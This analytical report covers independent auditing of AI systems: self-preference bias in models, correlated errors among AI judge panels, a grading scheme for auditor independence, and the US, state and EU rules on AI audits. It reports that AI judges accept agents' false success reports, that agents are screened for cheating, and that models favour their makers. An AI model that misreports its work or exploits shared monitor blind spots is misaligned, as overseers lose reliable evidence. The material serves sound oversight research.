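A model might also favour the company that made it, which matters if an auditor uses it to read documents. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. After adjusting for differences between models and stories, the paper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. The effect was about four times as large for xAI as for OpenAI, and the paper found no evidence of it for Google, Meta or Alibaba. *Value Leakage* (2026), which used different questions, also found that Claude models favoured Anthropic, but that GPT models were neutral and Gemini models were biased against Google.

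Finke and Casper found that models grading other models' answers did not favor those from their own developer's models, probably because the graders weren't told who had made the models they were grading. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models, sometimes falsely, which company had made them. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave higher ratings to job candidates or software associated with that company.

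Auditors should therefore remove company and model names before grading, although a judge model may still recognise the style of models from its own family. Removing names is easy for a chatbot's answers but hardly possible for a folder of incident reports, where the company's name, products and staff appear on every page. An auditor examining Anthropic would do better not to use Claude to summarise the company's incident reports.

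### Nine judges worth two

Many evaluators use a panel of AI judges from several companies and take a majority vote. This should work well if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

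The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Nine equally accurate judges who made independent mistakes would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine panel members agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculated that the panel provided only as much information as 2.18 independent judges. Ten people provided as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, by a similar calculation on three sets of questions.

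Choosing judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most closely correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. Sentence puzzles are very different from safety audits, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the majority, but other studies have also found correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

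A shared tendency to trust the agent's own account is particularly bad for audits of AI agents. In *OSReward* (2026), judges had to decide whether an agent had completed a computer task. Every judge's most common error was to accept an incomplete task as finished, because the judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Adding another judge would not help much if it believed the same false report. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that consistently make the same mistake produce no contradictions, so an auditor can't rely on contradictions to find it.

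### Grading an audit from 0 to 3

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a scheme that grades shared blind spots alongside more familiar kinds of dependence. The scheme is designed for AI agents, whether they are being audited or used as the auditor's tools. Each audit receives separate grades from 0 to 3 for its principal, its substrate (the technical components an AI system depends on) and its evidence.

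| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the auditor's AI shares with the auditee | Evidence: who could alter it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model family, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent itself, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different model version, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
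| 2 | An outside organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | Nobody after the record is signed and lodged with an outside witness, though the provider could fabricate it beforehand |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component; several vendors' models work alongside fixed-rule checks | Nobody, unless they compromise the attested hardware that produced the record |

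The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses the auditee's own model and relies on the agent's account of what it did, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If either side will not disclose which components it uses, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1.

The grades do not measure whether the auditor asked the right questions or examined enough. Even a perfectly secure record may be incomplete, for example when a program reaches its size limit and stops reading a file. Certisyn, a company that applied the scheme to its own records, had to exclude 82 of 3,413 web addresses because its software might have read them only in part. Ghanem and Al-Bander then added a requirement that each important record state whether the observation finished, what it covers and what it leaves out.

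### The arithmetic of shared misses

The formulas behind the substrate grade come from statistics and reliability engineering. Suppose the audited system misses a fault with probability *p*, and so does the auditor's AI. For two yes-or-no events with equal probabilities, the correlation *r* is

*r* = (chance that both miss − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

because *p*² is the chance that both would miss if they were independent, and *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of each. Rearranging gives:

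chance that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If *r* is 0, the chance is *p*². If *r* is 1, it is *p*, and the auditor's AI catches nothing that the system missed.

A similar calculation gives the value of a panel. The average of *n* checkers' misses has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average of *m* independent checkers has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* shows how many independent checkers the panel is worth:

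*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*m* never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the panel. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to Kohli's result, rounded to two votes. Solving 9/(1 + 8*r*) = 2 gives *r* = 0.4375. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes before rounding.

Suppose the audited system and an auditor's AI from another company each miss 10% of faults. If their misses were independent, 1% of faults would get past both. With a correlation of 0.44, about 4.9% would (0.01 + 0.4375 × 0.09). So out of 1,000 faults, the audited system would miss 100, and the auditor's AI would miss about 49 of those instead of 10. With Kohli's measured correlation, it would miss about 45.

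Ghanem and Al-Bander call this transfer only indicative, because Kohli's judges were doing evaluation tasks, not audits. They also acknowledge, as Taiko Toeda pointed out after replicating their calculations, that correlations between pairs of reviewers are not enough to calculate how many faults a whole panel would miss. With a correlation of 0.44, all nine reviewers on a panel could miss 4.64% of faults or only 0.94%, depending on whether some faults are impossible for any of them to spot or just hard to spot. Researchers would need to test panels of at least three to find out.

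### Where the 5.9% comes from

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's main example, an AI agent compares invoices with orders and delivery records and flags anything suspicious. The company's internal audit team checks this agent with a second one from the same model family, using logs that the provider controls. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0. In the paper's model, this audit finds and reports only 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed, even among the types of fault it can detect.

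The calculation starts with three assumptions: each agent misses 10% of faults, 90% of those misses have a shared cause, and the team reports 60% of what its agent finds. Shared causes therefore make both agents miss 9% of all faults. To bring each agent's total to 10%, it must also miss about 1.1% of the remaining 91% for reasons of its own. Both agents then miss

0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011² ≈ 0.0901

of all faults. Of the 10% that the first agent missed, the second misses 90.1% and catches 9.9%. The team reports 60% of these, which gives 5.9%.

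Ghanem and Al-Bander clearly state that they chose all of these inputs rather than measuring them. If the proportion of misses that are shared ranges from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human team might find, so the 5.9% is an estimate of what the second agent adds and should not be quoted as the share of faults that internal audits catch.

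In the example, the audit catches none of the cases in which an operator later rewrites the log, because nothing in a log that the operator can rewrite would reveal the change. This result doesn't depend on the percentages chosen for the example.

### Testing the lowest-grade rule

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that the overall grade should be the lowest of the separate grades, because someone seeking an undeserved good opinion needs only one weak point. A captured auditor will approve anything, a model shared with the auditee will miss what the auditee missed, and false evidence will support any conclusion. An average would let a strong grade hide a fatal weakness. Averaging the answers about scope, methods, conclusions and disclosure would have the same problem.

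But the rule treats a 2 on one scale as worth about as much as a 2 on another, and nothing guarantees this. Suppose somebody adds a grade between 1 and 2 on the substrate scale, so that the old 2 becomes 3 and the old 3 becomes 4. An audit with grades of 3, 2 and 3 would rise from an overall grade of 2 to 3, although the audit itself had not changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this problem, and their own model produces some awkward results. The last column of the table gives the share of missed faults that each audit would find and report, for the type of fault it handles worst.

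| Audit | Principal, substrate, evidence | Overall grade | Worst-case result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, separate components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
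| Suggested minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, separate components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

The internal team with separate components gets a lower grade than the suggested minimum for high-risk systems but scores higher in the model. It scores 51.6%, while another audit with the same overall grade of 1 scores 0%. These comparisons also depend on chosen numbers. If fixed-rule checks help only with the faults they were written for, the internal team's score falls to 30.6%, below that of the suggested minimum.

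Averaging the three grades overstated an audit's worst-case result in 92.2% of the 64 possible combinations, and taking the lowest grade overstated it in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in 15.6% but understated it more often. These results are a good argument against averaging, but not a strong one for the lowest grade in particular. The lowest grade is best used as a warning that something is missing. An audit whose lowest grade is 2 is not necessarily better than one whose lowest grade is 1. Readers need all three grades to compare audits, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish them.

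The principal scale also has gaps. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, so it does not fit grade 2, but it has no enforceable right of access, so it does not reach grade 3. Grade 2 also does not distinguish an outside firm that might be free to publish everything from one that might be free to publish nothing. No one has yet tested the scheme on real audits of agents with known faults. Certisyn applied the scheme to itself, which the scheme would treat as grade 0 evidence about Certisyn's independence.

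### Other vendors, fixed rules and a human signature

The simplest precaution is to keep a model from judging itself. *TensorBench* (2026), a test of programming agents, used Claude and GPT judges to check for signs of cheating. Two of the agents were built on the same models as the judges, and for each of these, the other judge's verdict was final. For the other five agents, both judges had to agree, and people could review the disagreements. This prevents self-preference, but the two judges may still make the same mistakes, and each has the final say on an agent built on a rival company's model.

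An auditor can avoid some of this by running open models on its own computers. No developer can then read the prompts, refuse the work or change the grading model during the audit. Open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so the auditor should first test their grading on answers whose correct grades it already knows.

Fixed-rule checks avoid learned blind spots. If an agent claims to have paid an invoice once, an ordinary program can count the payments. If it claims to have stayed inside a test network, a program can search the connection records. Such checks would catch many of the false success reports that AI judges accept. But a program can only check what somebody thought to specify, and if it reads the same incomplete records as the agent, it will make the same mistake. It also can't decide whether vague advice about a toxin amounts to dangerous help.

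Judgements of that kind need a person. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI models suggest problems and gather evidence, but require a named human with the authority to withhold the opinion to sign it. The signature gives little assurance if that person reads only what the AI judge has flagged, because any failures the judge missed are in the transcripts it passed. Suppose a judge correctly flags 300 failures in 300,000 transcripts. If people read a random 3,000 of the rest and find nothing wrong, the rest could still contain up to about 300 failures at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. That is as many as the judge found.

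The auditor can measure the judge's miss rate more directly by planting known failures among the transcripts. If the judge catches 150 of 200 planted failures, it probably misses about a quarter of similar failures. If it also finds 300 genuine failures, the true total is probably about 400. The auditor should also report how often the judge flags harmless transcripts, since a judge that flags everything would catch every planted failure. People can plant only failures they already know how to recognise, so they still need to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

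## The rules being written for AI auditors

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary, and developers and auditors could drop them at any time. Governments and standards bodies have begun to turn some of them into rules, which range from a one-page pledge to European laws with heavy fines. The rules differ on who may audit, who appoints the auditor, what access the auditor gets and which ties disqualify it.

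### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported, each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
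2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

*The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The four layers also do not specify what the auditor may see or whether anybody outside the company will read the report.

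The phrase "operating as intended" limits the audit further. If a company designs a filter to block dangerous requests in English, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter operates as intended even if the same requests succeed in French. To find that weakness, the auditor would have to assess whether the filter is good enough, which the accord does not clearly call for.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and that Anthropic's chief executive told reporters the accord was only "a start".

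A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is following up the accord. In October, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the accord gives the task force no penalty to impose. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could act against a company that advertised an audit it never had. A weak audit would be much harder to challenge, because the accord sets no standard for a good one.

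### The December deadlines

On 3 December, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX took part in the meeting in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other dates. By 31 December, each company must also form its internal team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

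The word "monitor" is a poor choice. The SEC does not let accountants do ongoing monitoring for a company they audit, because monitoring is the company's own job. An AI auditor that watched a model's behaviour day by day would supply part of the first layer and then judge whether it worked.

The order of the deadlines creates a similar danger. Companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will check. A company could easily ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be reviewing its own work.

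A company with four weeks to find an auditor will also tend to choose one it already knows. Anthropic could presumably name Accenture as its auditor, even though the two have a joint business selling Claude, because the accord prohibits no commercial ties between a company and its auditor.

### Laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

Three American states passed measures on AI audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws. It advised on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones.

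Illinois went furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, legally requires developers of frontier models to have an independent third-party audit every year, whereas the White House accord contains only a promise. The act also sets rules on access, on how long to keep the results and on publishing them.

California's two measures focus on auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations, the usual American name for private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Neither measure requires developers to hire an auditor, according to the coalition's description.

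The ban could have wide effects because many evaluators, including METR, are based in California. Those effects will depend largely on what counts as an audit. METR has said that it never claimed to have audited anything, and an evaluator that avoids the word might not have to register, even if it does much the same work. A register also shows only who has signed up, unless the state checks applicants' skills and finances.

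Virginia has so far ordered a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has passed no law on AI audits. The most detailed text is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The FRONTIER Act, which also proposes audits and transparency reports, is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

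By early December, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act contained no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The article describes two rivals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, Ripon Advance reported. But according to Transformer, neither the revised version nor its two rivals would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue.

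The June draft covers all four questions. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each would have to retain a licensed verification organisation within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that.

**Who may audit.** The director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, and the director would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The director would also have to revoke the licence if the auditor's methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified turned out to be less safe than required.

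The threat of revocation makes a lenient report more costly to the auditor. In the renewal example with $2 million in future fees, honesty was more profitable only if the chance of detection exceeded 16%. If the auditor would also lose a licence worth $10 million, that threshold would fall to 5.3%.

But the same threat could discourage auditors from correcting themselves. The draft gives an auditor seven days to tell the director when an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. An auditor that wrongly passed a model could lose its licence by giving this notice. A better rule would be more lenient with auditors who promptly report their own mistakes than with those whose mistakes somebody else finds.

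The developer chooses the auditor, and the hiring provisions do not limit how long it may keep the same auditor or how often it may switch. The director could order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings, similar to the backchecks in Gujarat. However, the draft does not require a different auditor for these, so a developer could apparently hire the same firm to confirm that firm's own results.

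**Access.** The developer must give the auditor timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for the work. The developer may set limits narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the auditor must describe any material limit in its report. These terms are far stronger than those in the accord.

The draft lists no banned ties. It requires the director to write rules on conflicts of interest and on the disclosure of auditors' funding, and the auditor's lead partner must certify that the firm complies. The director could ban free computing credits and joint sales ventures, or only require a disclosure form. The centre would also have a duty to speed up the adoption of AI, which might influence the choice.

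The draft creates a further risk of self-review, because the auditor must recommend corrective actions and then sign an opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate. Reporting that a safeguard fails against attacks in French is ordinary audit work. But if the auditor writes instructions for a new filter, it will be judging its own design six months later.

The required level of safety is also unusual. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring large medical advances could therefore pass with a level of risk that would cause a less beneficial model to fail. An auditor would have to estimate benefits as well as dangers, and the main source of optimistic forecasts about a model is its developer.

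The auditor's report would go to the centre's director, and state attorneys general could also request it. The draft exempts the report from freedom of information requests. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in September, could afford to pay that. The draft also allows a court order to comply, which would be harder to ignore.

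Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The point about records is sound, because an auditor who arrives every six months can test the current model but cannot observe a past meeting at which managers dismissed a warning.

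### European law and the code of practice

The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself, a power American regulators lack. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act (2024) allows this if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies with the law, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

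The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. They must be independent of every AI provider, not only the one under examination. A strict reading would exclude many of the people who know most about attacking these models, though it would also keep out a rival's contractors. The developer has no say in the appointment, so under Article 92 the experts don't depend on it to renew their contracts. But the article does not provide for regular evaluations, so the Commission has to decide to open each one.

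The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) covers routine testing. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign must show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The evaluators must not depend significantly on the developer for money, operations or management. A developer may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. The developer largely decides for itself whether either exception applies, although the AI Office can question its reasoning.

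The code gives testers more access and protection after a model's release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission. As long as evaluators follow certain rules, the developer may not retaliate against them by legal or technical means, and it normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

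The developer still selects the evaluators, though it must publish its selection criteria, and an "adequate" number could mean three or thirty. The free access threatens independence less than METR's free tokens do, because evaluators use it for the tests and the code requires developers to provide it. A developer that withdrew access after a harsh report would break its commitments.

The Digital Services Act (2022), which regulates online platforms, contains the most specific European list of banned ties. Article 37 makes platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must meet these conditions:

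- It has not sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and promises not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It has not carried out these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee does not depend on the result.

The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, answer the auditor's questions, and not hamper or unduly influence the work. Supplementary rules allow auditors to run experiments on a platform's algorithms.

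The 12-month rule would be useful for AI audits because it would stop a firm from helping to rebuild a chatbot's safeguards in March and certifying them in September. The other two conditions are weaker than they look. Limiting an auditor's years with one client did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, where many auditors filed them despite a three-year limit with the same factory. Banning fees that depend on the result prevents a bonus for a clean report, but the platform can still hire a different auditor the next year. Article 37 applies to platforms, so it does not cover a model merely because many people use it.

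### The standard for certification bodies

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) is an international standard for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. These bodies assess companies against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A national accreditation body can check whether a certifier meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006, which gives people who rely on its certificates some assurance that the certifier is supervised.

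ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules about competence in AI to an older standard for all certifiers of management systems. To limit self-review, the older standard bars certifiers from selling advice on management systems and requires them to wait two years before certifying a system they have internally audited. The company being certified still chooses and pays the certifier.

These rules would suit a bank that wants to know whether an AI supplier has a procedure for handling incidents, but they do little for someone who wants to know whether a model will help build a weapon. An auditor can confirm, without sending the model a prompt, that a developer has a red-teaming procedure, assigns trained staff to it and reviews the results. A developer could therefore earn the certificate honestly and then release a model whose safeguards fail.

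### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues set out the most complete plan for a profession of AI auditors. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computer security, its decisions and the models it uses only internally. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

At AAL-1, the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2, where the auditor sees more non-public information and takes less on trust. At AAL-4, the top level, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think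 that AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

The levels rate the audit, not the model. Readers need both the level and the auditor's conclusion, because an auditor could conclude at AAL-2 that a model is dangerous, and a developer that advertised only "an AAL-2 audit" would not be telling customers that.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. For example, an opinion on a chatbot's safeguards might lapse when the developer gives the chatbot access to email. This would be more useful than a yearly certificate for a product that can change every week.

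To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also propose standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between the industry and audit work. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

Accountancy limits how much of an audit firm's fees can come from one client, and laboratories that audit AI would find similar limits hard to meet. Under the IESBA code, an audit firm needs an additional outside review if one public-interest client supplies more than 15% of its fees for two years in a row, and it must normally resign after five such years. A laboratory that earned all its income equally from the six companies in the White House accord would get 16.7% from each, which is over the limit. It would need at least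 seven equal clients, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. A strict cap would therefore favour large firms with other business, unless specialists could get money from donors or a common fund.

Cooling-off periods have a similar drawback. US law makes accountants wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a company they audited. A similar rule for AI auditors would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. A ban on developers' former staff becoming auditors would keep them from auditing their old colleagues, but for a year or two it would also exclude people who know where the weaknesses are. Barring them only from auditing their former employer would keep most of the benefit and lose less expertise.

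### Overseeing the auditors

A reader can seldom tell a good audit from a poor one, because both may end in the same favourable opinion. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for published checks on audit quality.

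The PCAOB's experience supports the case for inspection. Its staff estimated that in about 46% of the company audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the problem across the profession. It still shows that qualified accountants with detailed rules often do inadequate work, even after two decades of inspections.

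Besides reading the auditor's files, an inspector of AI audits would need to repeat some of the tests and try a few new ones, because a file can be tidy even when the attacks it records were weak. The inspector would therefore need its own access to the models. If it depended on developers for that access, it would have the same weakness as the auditors it supervised.

### Warnings about weak audits

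The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on hiring algorithms, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

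The June draft in Congress illustrates the second danger. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. An auditor using that definition could ignore a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one person at a time. Limiting the audit to the worst risks is defensible because auditors' time is scarce, but the public should not read a favourable report as covering everyday harm.

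An audit could give a company a defence in court. An early version of California's SB 813 would have helped certified developers defend themselves against some injury claims. Such protection would give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor the law allows.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says that, despite a great deal of research, assessors still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they intend, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. A test may therefore not be informative even if a rule requires it every year.

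### The case for accreditation

Desai argues that accreditation would help verify that assessors are competent and impartial. Desai also wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and face independent quality review. Every signatory of the White House accord could adopt these rules without waiting for Congress.

Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and certified Anthropic's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. A rule that only accredited firms may audit would bring it more business and keep out some competitors. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could also get more work if audits became compulsory. The AI Underwriting Company has a joint offering with the American accountants' institute, and Desai praises that offering for retesting AI agents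 every quarter.

These interests are a reason to ask what accreditation would test, though they don't make the proposals wrong. Accreditation bodies are good at checking whether a firm has procedures, keeps records and separates advice from audit, but they have no settled way to check whether it can successfully attack a frontier model. If they examined only paperwork, an established firm with little skill in attacking models could pass while a small laboratory with excellent attackers failed. An accreditor could reduce this risk by giving applicants a model with hidden faults and counting how many they find. Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system.

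### Whether any rule guarantees large adversarial tests

The table compares the main instruments. It leaves out the Virginia study and the bills that Transformer describes.

| Instrument and status | Who may audit | Who appoints | Access | Ties it bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator | The developer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | An independent third party | The developer | Legal duties on access | Requires independence |
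| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | Registered auditors | Not covered | Standards still to come | Standards still to come |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Organisations with a federal licence | The developer | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | Left to later regulation |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (law) | The AI Office or its experts | The Commission | The model and its source code | Experts' ties to any AI provider |
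| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Qualified independent evaluators | The developer | After release, free access that includes the version with fewest safeguards | Significant dependence on the developer |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 (law for large platforms) | Independent organisations with proven expertise | The platform | Data, premises and answers to questions | Related services within 12 months, more than ten years' audits, result-dependent fees |
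| ISO/IEC 42006 (voluntary standard) | Certification bodies | The company | Evidence about the management system | Advice on management systems, recent internal audits |
| Frontier AI Auditing (proposal) | Accredited auditors | The company, under standard terms | Model internals, records and staff | Moves between industry and audit without a waiting period |

None of these instruments guarantees an auditor a particular number of runs. The EU code comes closest to a right to adversarial testing, because it combines free access, a version with few safeguards and protection from retaliation. But an evaluator who wanted 300,000 runs would have to persuade the developer, or eventually the AI Office, that fewer would be inadequate.

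Article 92 has the strongest enforcement. The Commission could presumably specify the number of runs and the speed in a request for access, and fine a developer that refused. An independent laboratory could use that power only if the Commission appointed it.

Under the June draft in Congress, an auditor could include large adversarial tests in the plan it submits for its licence, then argue that access for them is reasonably necessary. The developer might respond that a smaller sample is enough, or that a strict usage limit is a reasonable security measure. The dispute could continue until the next audit is due. Regulations requiring the developer to provide access for the tests in the approved plan would prevent most of these disputes.

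Rules about money cannot make up for too few test runs. An auditor with no shares in the developer, no other contracts with it and no friends there will still miss most rare failures if it can run the system only 1,000 times.
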